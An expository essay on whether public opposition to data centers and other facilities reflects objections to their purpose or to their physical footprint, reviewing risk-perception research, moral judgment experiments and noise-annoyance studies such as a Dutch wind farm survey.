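# Purpose and resource footprint in public opposition to technology

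## What does it mean to oppose a technology's purpose rather than its footprint?

People may oppose a technology because of its resource footprint, which is the physical burden a facility places on its surroundings in power, water, land, noise, emissions and traffic. They may also oppose its purpose, meaning what it is used for and the wider effects they expect from that use. Observers have trouble telling the two apart because people with either objection attend the same meetings to fight the same permits. This difficulty arose in earlier disputes over genetically modified crops, cell towers and bitcoin mines. It arose again with data centers in 2026, when protests spread to dozens of American states and New York and Texas paused permits for large ones, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*.

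A site that draws a constant 100 megawatts uses 876 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, whether it smelts aluminum, mines bitcoin, stores photographs or trains AI. That is about as much as 81,000 average American homes use, based on the estimate of 10,791 kilowatt-hours per home per year in *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

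The photographs and the AI would both sit in a data center, a building full of computers that store and process data. Data centers have long run streaming, email and search. Newer ones built for AI hold specialized chips that train and run models, as Axios' *The data center fight is heating up. Here's how they work* explains, and all data centers need cooling, often with water.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) describes Bitcoin's mining method, called proof-of-work, as a race to solve a puzzle. Bitcoin keeps its payment records in a chain of blocks. To add the next block, a miner must find a number that, run through a fixed formula, gives an output beginning with enough zeros. The only way to find one is to keep trying numbers, and the winner collects new coins (3.125 bitcoin a block since April 2024). The difficulty adjusts so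 that a block appears about every ten minutes however many machines are running, so adding machines uses more electricity without producing more coins.

To the people who trade in grid connections, these uses are close substitutes. Rockdale, a Texas town of about 5,900 people, has seen most of them on roughly the same ground. *Meet the ‘King of Bitcoin Mining’* (Tully, 2022) recounts how Alcoa closed what had once been the world's largest aluminum plant there, how the Chinese hardware maker Bitmain began mining bitcoin in the old smelter, and how Chad Harris started a bigger mine in 2019 on 100 acres of Alcoa forest down the road. Riot Platforms (2026), which now owns Harris's site, has leased 191 megawatts of it for 20 years to a frontier AI lab, one of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The lab will use the site's existing grid connection. Alcoa has also been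 trying to sell ten former US smelter sites to buyers that need a lot of power, and Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026) names a bitcoin firm as the likely buyer of one in upstate New York.

Rockdale is not a clean test of whether neighbors see a smelter, a cryptocurrency mine and an AI data center as substitutes. Harris's team left a town meeting convinced that the town needed revitalization, so residents may have been ready to welcome almost any employer. The three facilities also differ in how they sound and how many people they employ.

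A clean test of whether purpose matters would hold the footprint fixed, change the purpose, and see whether support changes. If support changes only when the footprint does, people may cite purpose as a reason, but it doesn't affect their support. Purpose and footprint can both matter, so it is useful to measure how much of the difference in support each accounts for.

### Four things inside "purpose"

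"Purpose" covers several things that can vary separately. In a 100-megawatt data center, the *use* is what the computers do, such as storing records or training a model. The *beneficiary* is whoever people believe gains from it. If a hedge fund's records replaced a hospital's, the use would still be storage, but the beneficiary would change. The *operator* is the company or public body that runs the data center. The *expected effects* are what people think the technology will do to the world at large, such as changing unemployment. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that Andy Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, wrote that a two-point move in unemployment would bring a "real populist backlash" if people blamed AI for it.

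Different objections call for different remedies. A resident who distrusts the operator might accept the same servers if a public utility took them over, but neither a new owner nor a move to the next county would address the concern of someone who expects AI to destroy jobs.

Surveys seldom separate objections to a technology's purpose from objections to its footprint. Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm, surveyed 6,872 registered voters in May 2026 and found that attitudes toward AI and large technology companies were a better indicator of opposition to data centers than living near one, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026). This suggests that purpose matters, but the finding is a correlation and doesn't separate views of the technology's use, its operator and its expected effects. Footprint may also explain some of the opposition,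 because distance is a poor measure of some burdens. Higher electricity bills, for example, affect every customer of the utility, however far they live from the data center.

### Three routes from purpose to opposition

Suppose, roughly, that a person supports a facility when *b* − *c* − *m* is above zero, where *b* is the benefit they see in it, *c* is the burden they believe it imposes, and *m* is any objection they have to its purpose as such. On a pure footprint explanation, only the facility's real footprint affects support, and it does so by changing *c*. Purpose could affect any of the three terms.

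Direct objection works through *m*. Someone who thinks nobody should build more capable AI will oppose a facility for it even if the facility makes no noise, uses no water and runs on solar power. Offers of money may not win them over either, if they hold what psychologists call a protected value, one they refuse to trade for money or other benefits.

Opposition based on a shortage of benefit works through *b* and requires no mistake or moral objection. According to figures Axios cites, golf courses, cattle and steel production all use more water than data centers. A person who knows this can still accept a golf course and reject a data center because they think only the golf course puts the water to worthwhile use. Their complaint about water is sincere and the footprint is real, but how much water use they will accept depends on its purpose. A local benefit, such as lower taxes, ought to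 make them more willing to accept the data center.

The remaining route is an inflated burden, in which people who disapprove of a purpose come to overestimate *c*. The best evidence comes from outside technology. In *No Child Left Alone* (2016), Ashley Thomas, Kyle Stanford and Barbara Sarnecka asked people to judge the danger to a child left alone for less than an hour, varying only the parent's reason for being away within each scenario. According to the university's account of the work, UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016), 1,328 participants rated the danger on a scale from 1 to 10. They rated it higher when the mother had left on purpose than when an accident had kept her away, and higher when she had gone to meet an illicit lover than when she had gone to work. The researchers had expected that letting participants express their disapproval in a separate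 question about the mother's morals would lower the danger ratings, but it raised them.

Other studies report similar results. In UC Irvine's *Study finds moral judgements cloud risk perceptions of COVID-19 exposure*, two people are stuck in a crowded elevator for the same 20 minutes, and readers tend to rate the one going to buy drugs as more likely to be infected than the one going to help a neighbor. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, participants, including judges and attorneys, rated intentional harms as more severe than equivalent accidental harms.

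The scenarios describe one person's conduct rather than a factory or a server hall, and conduct invites moral judgment in a way that a zoning application may not. In Science News' *Moral judgments about an activity’s COVID-19 risk can lead people astray*, a co-author called the elevator study's effects small but potentially consequential. Inflating the burden also closely resembles the affect heuristic, the habit of judging risks and benefits by an overall feeling of liking or disliking, which doesn't require moral disapproval.

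### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that the footprints do differ. A conventional data center draws around 10 to 25 megawatts and an AI-focused one 100 megawatts or more, according to the International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*. So the 100-megawatt photo store in the worked example is unusual, and a person who fears an AI data center more than an ordinary one may simply be right that it uses more power.

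Geographic concentration also matters. The IEA estimates that data centers use about a quarter of the electricity supply in Virginia and a fifth in Ireland, compared with 1.5% of consumption worldwide. A large smelter draws about 750 megawatts, more than most data centers. But IO+'s *The energy industry needs to understand more about compute* points out that data centers cluster near major cities, on grids with little spare capacity, and that a developer can finish one in two or three years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight.

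Two sites that use the same amount of electricity can also have different footprints. Bitcoin miners can shut down when the grid is short of power, and EIA lists them as major participants in a Texas program under which large users cut back at peak hours. A site that shuts down on the hottest afternoons strains the grid less than one that cannot. But a mine cooled by thousands of fans may be far louder than a liquid-cooled building that uses the same power. The figure of 876 gigawatt-hours covers electricity but not water, noise, land or traffic.

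Another rival explanation is that people object when a project burdens the local area but its benefits go elsewhere. A utility that builds a power plant to serve a new mine may raise everyone's rates to pay for it, though the Congressional Research Service adds that extra sales can also lead a utility to lower them. This objection is close to one about who benefits, but the two can be distinguished. A resident whose complaint is that the gains all go elsewhere should object just as much to a vaccine plant on the same terms.

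The effects of novelty and media coverage are harder to determine. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* reports that a quarter of American adults had heard nothing at all about data centers in January 2026, and people may distrust an unfamiliar building whatever goes on inside it. But Pew also found that those who had heard a lot were more negative than those who had heard a little, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity were the only cause. News coverage could explain this difference, but it could equally be that worried people read more about data centers.

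### Four kinds of evidence

*Stated reasons*, the ones that opponents give in surveys, hearings and lawsuits, are plentiful. Udinmwen (2026), in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.*, reports a study of hundreds of local government meetings in which 90% of public comments on data centers were negative, with water and power the main concerns. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) draws on Reddit comments in a similar way. But people choose reasons to suit the forum. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected one data center's plan because it lacked information on matters such as its source of water, and that a state lawmaker warned them they had no authority to impose a moratorium, a temporary halt to new projects. An opponent who fears AI would do better to talk about water there. Conversely, a neighbor who is bothered by noise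 may make a grander argument.

Even sincere answers may not show what drives people's opinions. About two-thirds of respondents in a YouGov poll expected a data center to raise local electricity prices, but concerns about the community's quality of life were twice as important as electricity prices in explaining their support, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026).

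In a *comparison between facilities*, the same poll found data centers less popular than auto factories and warehouses but more popular than petrochemical plants. These facilities also differ in smell, jobs, traffic and much else, so we cannot attribute the gaps in support to purpose alone.

Comparisons within one place are better, and one from Hood County counts against the purpose explanation. Residents there spent months complaining about the fans of a 300-megawatt bitcoin mine, and about 150 of them came to a meeting on a proposed power plant beside it, according to The Texas Tribune's *Power plant expansion tied to Bitcoin mining faces backlash* (2024). Two years later, residents were packing meetings to fight data centers, so the resistance continued even though the use had changed. But the kind of operator had not changed much. In a Texas Tribune report on the mine (2025), one resident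 told the county judge, "We're tired of billion dollar companies coming in and ruining our lives."

Survey experiments come closest to a clean test. Researchers show randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, so that differences in the answers can be traced to the wording. In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Clark and Halsey (2026) kept the purpose fixed. All 2,247 registered voters in their study read about the water and electricity that a Microsoft data center used in a month for training AI. One group also learned that the water would supply seven golf courses, and another that the electricity would run 100,000 homes or a new smelter. The comparisons made little difference, and more than 60% were opposed. This is evidence against the idea that people object only because they lack a sense of scale. Since everyone read about the same purpose, the study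 cannot show whether a different one would have changed their answers.

The main weakness of such experiments is that a label conveys more information than the researcher intends. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) give the example that respondents are more likely to place a country in Europe when it is described as "a democracy". An experiment isolates the intended factor only if both wordings leave respondents with the same beliefs about everything else.

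Data centers break this condition easily. *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (ITIF, 2026) reports an August 2026 poll in which net support (the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed) was +18 for data centers that serve banking, streaming and photo storage and −2 for those that train AI. The wording gave no size for either, so some respondents may have pictured a bigger building for AI. That would be a sound inference about the footprint, but in the data it would look exactly like the inflated burden.

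Dafoe and colleagues tested some ways to fix this problem. Asking people to think in the abstract did not work. Spelling out details, such as 100 megawatts in both versions, kept beliefs about those details and closely related ones the same across versions, but not beliefs about the rest. A story in which chance assigns the factor of interest tended to work for all these beliefs. For data centers, the story might describe a finished building whose owner draws lots to choose between a bank and an AI company.

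*Change over time* can show whether opposition rises and falls with views of the technology or with its physical growth. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found local opposition to new data centers at 61%, up 12 points from its survey in February and March, while broader views of AI stayed stable. A simple purpose explanation would predict that views of AI worsened too. A weakness of this comparison is that several possible causes changed at once. Electricity demand from data centers grew 17% in 2025, against 3% for electricity as a whole, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, and press coverage and organized protest were also growing. Views of AI may also have held steady while more people came to connect them with local data centers.

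## Why do people judge equal risks differently?

The idea that disapproval inflates a burden is one answer to an older question about why people put up with some risks and fight others that are no more likely to kill them. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, tried to measure how much risk the public would accept from a technology in return for its benefits by looking at what people already did. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, this "revealed preference" method is based on the assumption that society has settled by trial and error on roughly the right balance of risk and benefit for each activity. If so, accident records and economic data should show which balances people find acceptable.

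Starr concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit. This difference depends on whether people choose the activity, whatever its purpose. He also concluded that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. If this relationship held, people would tolerate far more risk from a technology with a useful purpose.

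Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked Starr's data and got quite different numbers. Part of the evidence for the cube law came from miners, whose accident rates rose with roughly the cube of their hourly wage. Otway and Cohen estimated that a miner would earn about $2.00 an hour even in a perfectly safe mine. When they counted only pay above that amount as payment for danger, the relationship became almost a straight line. In an invented example, a raise from $2.50 to $3.00 increases the whole wage by 20% but doubles the part above $2.00. A cube law based on the whole wage predicts about 70% more accidents, since 1.2 cubed is about 1.7, while a proportional relationship based on the part above $2.00 predicts 100% more. If the actual increase from one mine to the other is somewhere between 70% and 100%, the data will look like a cube or a straight line depending on whether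 the benefit is the whole wage or only the part above $2.00.

The evidence from everyday activities was no stronger. For voluntary activities, Otway and Cohen's best fit to Starr's points had risk rising with benefit to the power of 1.8. The involuntary curve had only four points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards), and Starr had placed natural hazards arbitrarily because they have no benefit. Without that point, the best fit had risk rising with the sixth power of benefit. The fitted curves cross, so no single ratio such as 1,000 can describe the gap between them. The points also depended heavily on how benefits were valued. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would fall without it, while Otway and Cohen got at most about $100 from the output of the utilities.

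A deeper problem with inferring preferences from accident records is that the records measure actual risks, while people act on the risks they perceive. Other factors, such as income, also affect what people do. Starr had noted that car travel grew as it became safer, but Otway and Cohen pointed out that while participation rose about sevenfold, disposable income rose about fourfold, so more people could afford cars. They accepted that personal control matters and that people weigh benefits against risks, but doubted that anyone could derive a simple law from the data.

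### Thirty activities on nine scales

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two co-authors (1978) surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, pesticides, skiing, surgery and home appliances. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports an almost unchanged repeat of the study, carried out in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online.

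Some participants rated how much each item benefits society, counting jobs, money, enjoyment and health, and ignoring its risks. The others rated the risk of dying from it and ignored the benefits. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scaled the rest against it, so that an item twice as risky got a 20. Then everyone judged whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. Finally, everyone rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales:

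- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death would come at once or later
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
- how precisely science knows it
- whether skill or care can avert the harm
- whether the risk is new or familiar
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

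Many of these ratings are correlated. For example, when people rate an item as new, they also tend to think that those exposed to it know little about it. The researchers used factor analysis, which replaces overlapping measures with a few underlying dimensions, and found that two were enough. As later studies came to define them, *dread* combines gut fear with lack of control and the potential for many deaths, and *unknown* combines newness, delayed effects and poor understanding. In 2013 the two dimensions accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine ratings.

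People judge equal risks differently mainly because they dread some hazards more than others. According to Slovic and colleagues, the higher a hazard's score on dread, the riskier laypeople think it is, the more they want its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they want. Experts' judgments follow expected deaths per year much more closely. Mistaken beliefs about the number of deaths don't fully explain this difference, because laypeople who are asked for annual deaths give estimates somewhat like the technical ones. When they are asked about "risk", they also consider things like the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations.

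So far this has little to do with purpose, and one comparison is evidence against purpose as an explanation. In the 2013 ratings, electric power scored 33 for risk and nuclear power 64. A nuclear power station's purpose is to make electricity, so its purpose can't be what frightens people. The benefit scores also differed, at 86 and 58, but nuclear stations supply only part of the country's electricity. Nuclear power stands out in how people imagine it going wrong. On the scale from one death at a time to mass death, it scored almost 6 out of 7. Slovic and colleagues also mention a suggestion by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky that its resemblance to nuclear warfare might fuel the debate. If so, people would be reacting to a different use of a related technology.

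None of the nine scales measures what an activity is for. The benefit rating comes closest, but the evidence on it is mixed. In 1978 people accepted somewhat more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. The correlations were 0.42 among those who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits, which supports the direction of Starr's claim but not anything close to a cube law. In 2013 the correlations were −0.19 and −0.12, neither distinguishable from zero. Adding perceived benefit to the two dimensions didn't help Fox-Glassman and Weber predict either perceived or acceptable risk.

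I would not take the 2013 result as proof that benefit is irrelevant, because the measure of acceptable risk is odd.

Handguns got the highest risk score (77) and a low benefit score (26), yet on average participants thought the present risk from handguns was about right. Participants had read in the instructions that an unacceptable risk calls for serious action such as legislation, so their answers may partly reflect views on gun control. The samples were also small and of different kinds, and many of the 30 activities had become safer since 1978.

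### Liking, disliking and judged risk

Among the 30 averages in the 2013 data, perceived risk and perceived benefit were unrelated, but within one person's judgments they are often related. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported in 1994 that people who saw a technology as highly beneficial tended to see it as low in risk, and that this was linked to how favorably they felt about it overall. If anything, dangerous technologies should tend to be more beneficial, since people have little reason to keep one that is dangerous and useless. Averages can hide the pattern in individual judgments because the ratings of someone who hates pesticides and someone who strongly favors them cancel out.

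This evidence led to the affect heuristic. But a correlation can't show that the feeling comes first. Perhaps people look at the risks, decide a technology is dangerous, and dislike it for that reason.

Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson therefore ran an experiment, published in 2000, in which they gave people information about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each version described either the benefit or the risk as high or low and said nothing about the other. People tended to change their judgment of the other anyway. For example, those who learned that the benefit was high tended to lower their estimate of the risk. In a separate experiment, time pressure strengthened the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit, as we'd expect if people fall back on a feeling when they can't stop to analyze.

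A technology's purpose can affect opposition through judged risk only if people see a facility as more dangerous because they think it is pointless. Emir Efendić and colleagues tested this in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), a replication with two larger studies. They again found a strong inverse relationship between judged risk and benefit, but emphasizing that the benefits were low did not change judged risk. The affect heuristic therefore replicates in general, but the evidence is weakest for the effect of low benefit on judged risk, which an explanation based on purpose most needs.

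Readers' inferences could also explain some of the effect. A reader who learns that a technology is very valuable might reasonably suppose that engineers and regulators have taken more care over it. This is the problem of information equivalence again, which is hard to avoid when the experiment changes a fact about the technology itself.

### When people disapprove of the reason

The experiments in *No Child Left Alone* are a cleaner test, because Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka changed only the reason for the parent's absence. UC Irvine describes a 10-month-old asleep for 15 minutes in a cool car in a gym's underground garage, and an 8-year-old reading for 45 minutes in a coffee shop a block from home. *Don't leave your kids near judgmental strangers* adds a 2½-year-old who spends 20 minutes at home with a snack and the film *Frozen*, and a 6-year-old who spends 25 minutes in a park about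 a mile from her house.

In each situation, the mother was absent for one of five reasons. A car had hit her and briefly knocked her unconscious, or she had chosen to go to work, volunteer for a charity, relax or meet a lover. The average danger rating across all the situations was 6.99 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2.63, according to the extracts from the paper in Bet On It's *Helicopter Parenting and Moral Causation*. The most common rating was 10. Because so many ratings were already at the top of the scale, disapproval had limited room to push ratings higher, and the experiments may understate its effect.

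People rated the danger lowest when the mother was away because of an accident and highest when she was meeting a lover. If anything, the accident should be more dangerous, because a mother who plans to leave can buckle the baby in, park in the shade or give an older child a phone, while one who has just been hit by a car can't. The researchers concluded that people think leaving children alone is not only dangerous and therefore immoral, but also "immoral and therefore dangerous".

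Only the comparison between the lover and the job isolates purpose, since both absences are deliberate, but a skeptic also has a stronger objection here. Readers may suppose that a woman who leaves a toddler to see her lover is a careless parent in general, and so less likely to have parked in the shade. That would be an inference about the child's actual situation, even though the story never mentions it.

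Participants' judgments depended on who left the child as well as why. When the researchers replaced the mothers with fathers but kept the reason and the child's location the same, participants treated an absence for work more like an accident. They did not do this for mothers. In the data center case, this resembles an effect of who operates the facility more than of what it is used for. *Collabra* later published a correction to the article, which anyone reusing the exact figures should check.

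O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*, separated the morality of a person's reason from its importance, which the parenting stories had not done. They used six stories, including the one about the man stuck in an elevator. In each, they kept the exposure the same but varied whether the person's reason for being there was morally good, neutral or bad, and whether it was of high or low importance. The sample was 841 Americans, and the researchers registered their main hypotheses and methods in advance.

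Participants rated the risk of infection higher when the reason was morally bad than when it was good, though only by 0.11 standard deviations. The reason's importance made no reliable difference in the main analysis, though it did in a version of the model with different statistical assumptions. Good reasons did not significantly lower perceived risk compared with neutral ones. Similarly, in an earlier master's thesis, *What's Wrong is Wrisky*, Relihan-Johnson (2018) found that people judged actions with bad intentions riskier than the same actions with good or ambiguous ones. Judgments of actions with good and ambiguous intentions tended not to differ.

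Together with Efendić's results, these findings suggest that people see extra risk in things they think are wrong. There is much less evidence that they do so for things they merely think are unimportant. If this carries over to facilities, thinking a data center is useless would lower the benefit people see in it without making it seem noisier or more water-intensive, and advertising a noble purpose would do little to reduce the burden people perceive. Whether it carries over is very uncertain, because none of the moral experiments involved a facility.

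Some evidence suggests that the effect extends beyond personal conduct to public policy. Relihan-Johnson describes an experiment by Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto (2012) in which people read an essay arguing that the death penalty was morally right or wrong in itself. Those who read that it was wrong became less confident that it deters crime, compared with those who read that it was right. This experiment measured beliefs about what a policy achieves. Noise researchers have been able to test more directly whether people's estimates of a physical nuisance change in the same way.

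### Trust in whoever runs it

Few people can check a reactor's safety record or a seed company's field trials, so they have to decide whom to trust. The Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist made trust central to his explanation of how people judge risk. In a 2000 study, he found that people who trusted the institutions and companies using gene technology saw more benefit and less risk in it, and that these perceptions predicted acceptance. That same year, he and George Cvetkovich found that trust was strongly related to judged risks and benefits for hazards people knew little about, but not for hazards they felt they knew well.

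This explains how the same machine, used for the same purpose, could provoke different reactions under different owners. It also suggests that trust should matter less as a technology becomes familiar. But whether trust comes first is disputed. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon, who studied British attitudes to genetically modified food, argued in 2005 that trust in regulators was more a consequence of people's overall attitude than a cause of it. Someone who already dislikes a technology has an easy reason to distrust the people who approve it. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in a survey taken at one time.

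Other critics thought the argument about risk was a proxy for other concerns. According to Slovic and colleagues, Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas argued in 1982 that the hidden agenda was whether the institutions making decisions were legitimate and whether hazards and benefits were distributed fairly. If so, people's estimates of danger would express these other objections, and reducing the danger would not settle the dispute.

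### Risk as a sign of how people want to live

In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky published the best-known attack on the psychological approach, arguing that it ignored the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. In their view, people who share a way of life single out the dangers that discredit rival ways of life. People who want a more equal society, for instance, will be quick to see pollution as a threat, because blaming industry for harm is also a way to argue against the inequality they associate with it.

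Norms about what is safe for children vary between countries. Scientific American reports that on a trip to Norway, Ashley Thomas noticed that people often leave infants in strollers outside cafés. Most Scandinavians find this acceptable, while Americans are more likely to think the child is in danger.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, put the theory into a form psychologists could test. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* keeps the central claim, that people perceive risks in ways that reflect and reinforce their commitment to a way of life, and adds psychological mechanisms to explain how. Kahan and his colleagues measure whether people favor hierarchy or equality, and whether they put the individual or the community first.

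In an experiment published in 2009, Kahan's team compared people who had read balanced information about the risks and benefits of nanotechnology with people who had read none. People with different outlooks had similar views of nanotechnology if they hadn't read the information, but among those who had, people who favored markets and hierarchy were more positive than people who favored equality and community. Most participants had known little about nanotechnology, so they can't all have been repeating an established party line. The result also casts doubt on the hope that explaining a new technology is enough to bring people together.

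Cultural accounts explain risk judgments by factors closely related to a technology's purpose, but not by purpose itself. A person who sees a new industry as a win for big business is reacting to who benefits and to the industry's expected effects on society, and might react the same way to an industry with an entirely different use.

### Why hazards differ and why people differ

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, argued that the psychometric studies appeared successful largely because of averaging. Researchers had usually averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard and then explained the differences between the averages. When he looked at individual ratings, the standard psychometric characteristics explained only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk, and cultural theory explained even less.

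A simple calculation shows how both figures can be right. Suppose that a hazard's dreadfulness accounts for 20% of the variation in individual risk ratings, and that the other 80% is personal and unrelated from one rater to the next. Averaging over 75 people, the number in the 2013 study, divides the personal part by 75, leaving about 1% of the original total variation. Dread then explains roughly 95% of the variation in the averages, even though it predicts any one person's ratings poorly.

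Sjöberg's second complaint was that dread may result from seeing something as risky, which would make using dread to explain perceived risk nearly circular. He also argued that the standard list of characteristics left out an important one, the sense that a technology tampers with nature or is immoral, and found that adding it improved the predictions. This part of his critique most favors a purpose explanation, although people can object to tampering with nature because of how a technology works as well as what it is for.

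Averages are appropriate for the psychometric studies because these set out to explain why the public fears some hazards more than others. A government deciding where to expect resistance needs to know that nuclear waste will alarm people more than X-rays do, but it doesn't need to know which resident will be most alarmed. Slovic and colleagues had themselves begun to study whether group averages hold for individuals, and concluded that there was "no universal cognitive map". Fox-Glassman and Weber also accept that averages hide variation and probably make people look more consistent than they are. Siegrist and two colleagues later used a method that keeps each person's ratings separate, and found much the same dimensions along with substantial differences between people.

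Both questions come up in disputes about facilities. Dread and unfamiliarity are much more helpful in explaining differences between hazards, such as why a town resists a data center but not a warehouse, than differences between people, such as why one neighbor signs the petition and another doesn't.

### Which findings are about purpose

Only a few of these studies change what something is for while keeping the physical situation the same. They include the comparison between the mother at work and the mother with her lover, and the COVID-19 stories with good and bad reasons. Starr's cube law and Finucane's experiment concern how much good a technology does, which is part of purpose in the broader sense. But Starr's law rests on fragile data, and participants in Finucane's experiment may have made inferences about safety.

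The contrast between accidental and deliberate absence shows that people judge a risk more harshly when it results from a deliberate choice. Every facility is there on purpose, so intention can't explain why people prefer one to another. Starr's gap between voluntary and involuntary risks is about control, which is also part of dread. The rest of dread, especially the potential to kill many people at once, is mostly about what the hazard could physically do, so it belongs with the footprint if the fear is accurate. The unknown dimension is about unfamiliarity, which can fade while the purpose stays the same. Nuclear power stood out on this dimension in 1978 but ranked only tenth of the 30 items in 2013. Siegrist's findings are about the operator.

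## Does the same noise annoy people more when they dislike its source?

Noise allows a more direct test than most nuisances, because researchers can measure or calculate the sound that reaches a house and then ask the people inside how much it bothers them. Researchers call this reported bother noise annoyance, to distinguish it from the sound level in decibels (dB). The decibel scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 3 dB doubles the energy of a sound and an increase of 10 dB multiplies it by ten. Noise surveys usually use dBA, a version that gives more weight to the pitches people hear best.

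### From decibels to annoyance

An exposure-response curve shows what share of residents are highly annoyed at each level of noise. Lechner and Kirisits (2022), in *The Effect of Land-Use Categories on Traffic Noise Annoyance*, built several of these curves from interviews with about 2,000 people in the Austrian state of Tyrol. They used the calculated noise level at the most exposed wall of each home, averaged with extra weight given to the evening and night. Residents rated their annoyance on an 11-point scale, and those who answered 8, 9 or 10 counted as highly annoyed. The researchers then used logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the probability of high annoyance at each noise level.

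The relationship between noise level and annoyance differs by source. *Project WINDFARMperception* (van den Berg, Pedersen and colleagues, 2008) reproduces curves in which aircraft noise averaging 60 dB highly annoys about 18% of people, compared with 13% for road traffic and 8% for trains. This doesn't necessarily mean that people dislike planes more than trains, since sounds with the same average level can differ in other ways, such as pitch and how suddenly they start.

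The curves also predict groups much better than individuals. Griffiths and Swan cite a 1976 traffic survey by Langdon in which the noise level explained 72% of the variation in median responses but only 10% of the variation between individuals. Sjöberg criticized the same effect of averaging in studies of perceived risk. Some of the other 90% is measurement error, since people don't answer survey questions consistently and a calculated noise level can be wrong for a particular house. People's opinions of the source could explain some of the rest.

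### Beliefs that go with annoyance

In *Effect of Personal and Situational Variables on Noise Annoyance*, Fields (1992) searched about 680 publications from 282 surveys of residents for factors other than noise level that explain annoyance. A factor usually counted as important in a survey if it made as much difference as 3 dB of noise, changed the share of annoyed people by five percentage points, or explained 1% of the variation in annoyance. These thresholds are low, so an "important" effect may be small. Fields accepted a factor if more than half of the surveys that examined it found an important effect.

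All five attitudes passed the test, but none of the nine demographic factors did, including age, sex, income, education and home ownership. People were more annoyed by the noise if they feared its source, believed the authorities could control the noise, were sensitive to noise in general, noticed other problems such as fumes, or thought its source was unimportant.

The belief that a noise source is unimportant comes closest to an objection to its purpose. Only four surveys had examined this belief, and three found an effect. The evidence on fear is much stronger, since all 21 surveys found an effect. But fear of a plane crash is about physical danger, and the belief that pilots or officials could reduce the noise is about how they do their jobs.

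Fields also found little support for the idea that people tolerate noise from things that benefit them. Only 4 of 18 surveys found less annoyance among people who worked for the source or used it, such as frequent flyers. Fields suggested that bad experiences as an employee or passenger might cancel out any goodwill. Newer evidence from China is more favorable. *The Impact of Non-Acoustic Factors on Chinese Community Response to Noise* (Wang, Ma and Wang, 2025) reviews 42 studies and cites four in which people who often traveled by car or plane reported less annoyance. However, frequent travelers may have got used to the noise.

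### The Dutch wind farm study

The best-known evidence that people mind a noise less when they benefit from its source comes from the Netherlands. In 2007, van den Berg and colleagues surveyed people who lived within 2.5 kilometers of a modern wind turbine that had at least one other nearby, and got 725 responses (37%). For each home, they calculated the turbine sound outside in a fairly strong wind. Levels ranged from 24 to 54 dBA.

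About 14% of respondents profited from turbines, mostly by owning or holding shares in them. These people tended to live closer to the turbines and so were exposed to more noise. At a given sound level, they were as likely as other respondents to notice the turbines, and they described the sound in the same terms. But only 3% of them were rather or very annoyed by it outdoors, compared with 12% of those who did not profit.

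The gap is wider among people exposed to the same sound level. The table shows how many people in each group were rather or very annoyed. The right-hand column covers everyone in the sample except those who did not profit, so it includes the 99 people who profited and 23 whose status is unknown.

| Calculated sound level | Did not profit | Profited or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 dBA | 4 of 166 (2%) | 0 of 12 |
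| 30–35 dBA | 16 of 199 (8%) | 0 of 14 |
| 35–40 dBA | 28 of 140 (20%) | 0 of 19 |
| 40–45 dBA | 15 of 60 (25%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| Above 45 dBA | 6 of 21 (29%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Above 40 dBA, 26% of those who did not profit were annoyed, compared with 5% of those who did. After adjusting for sound level, van den Berg and colleagues estimated that profiting cut the odds of annoyance to about a twentieth. The estimate is rough because so few people who profited were annoyed, and anything from a seventieth to a fifth would fit the data.

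In the full results, people who profited were much less likely to be seriously annoyed by the noise, but 13% of them were slightly annoyed, the same share as among everyone else. University of Groningen's *Economic benefit*, a short public account of the project, therefore slightly overstates the finding when it reports that the noise "just doesn't annoy" people who profit.

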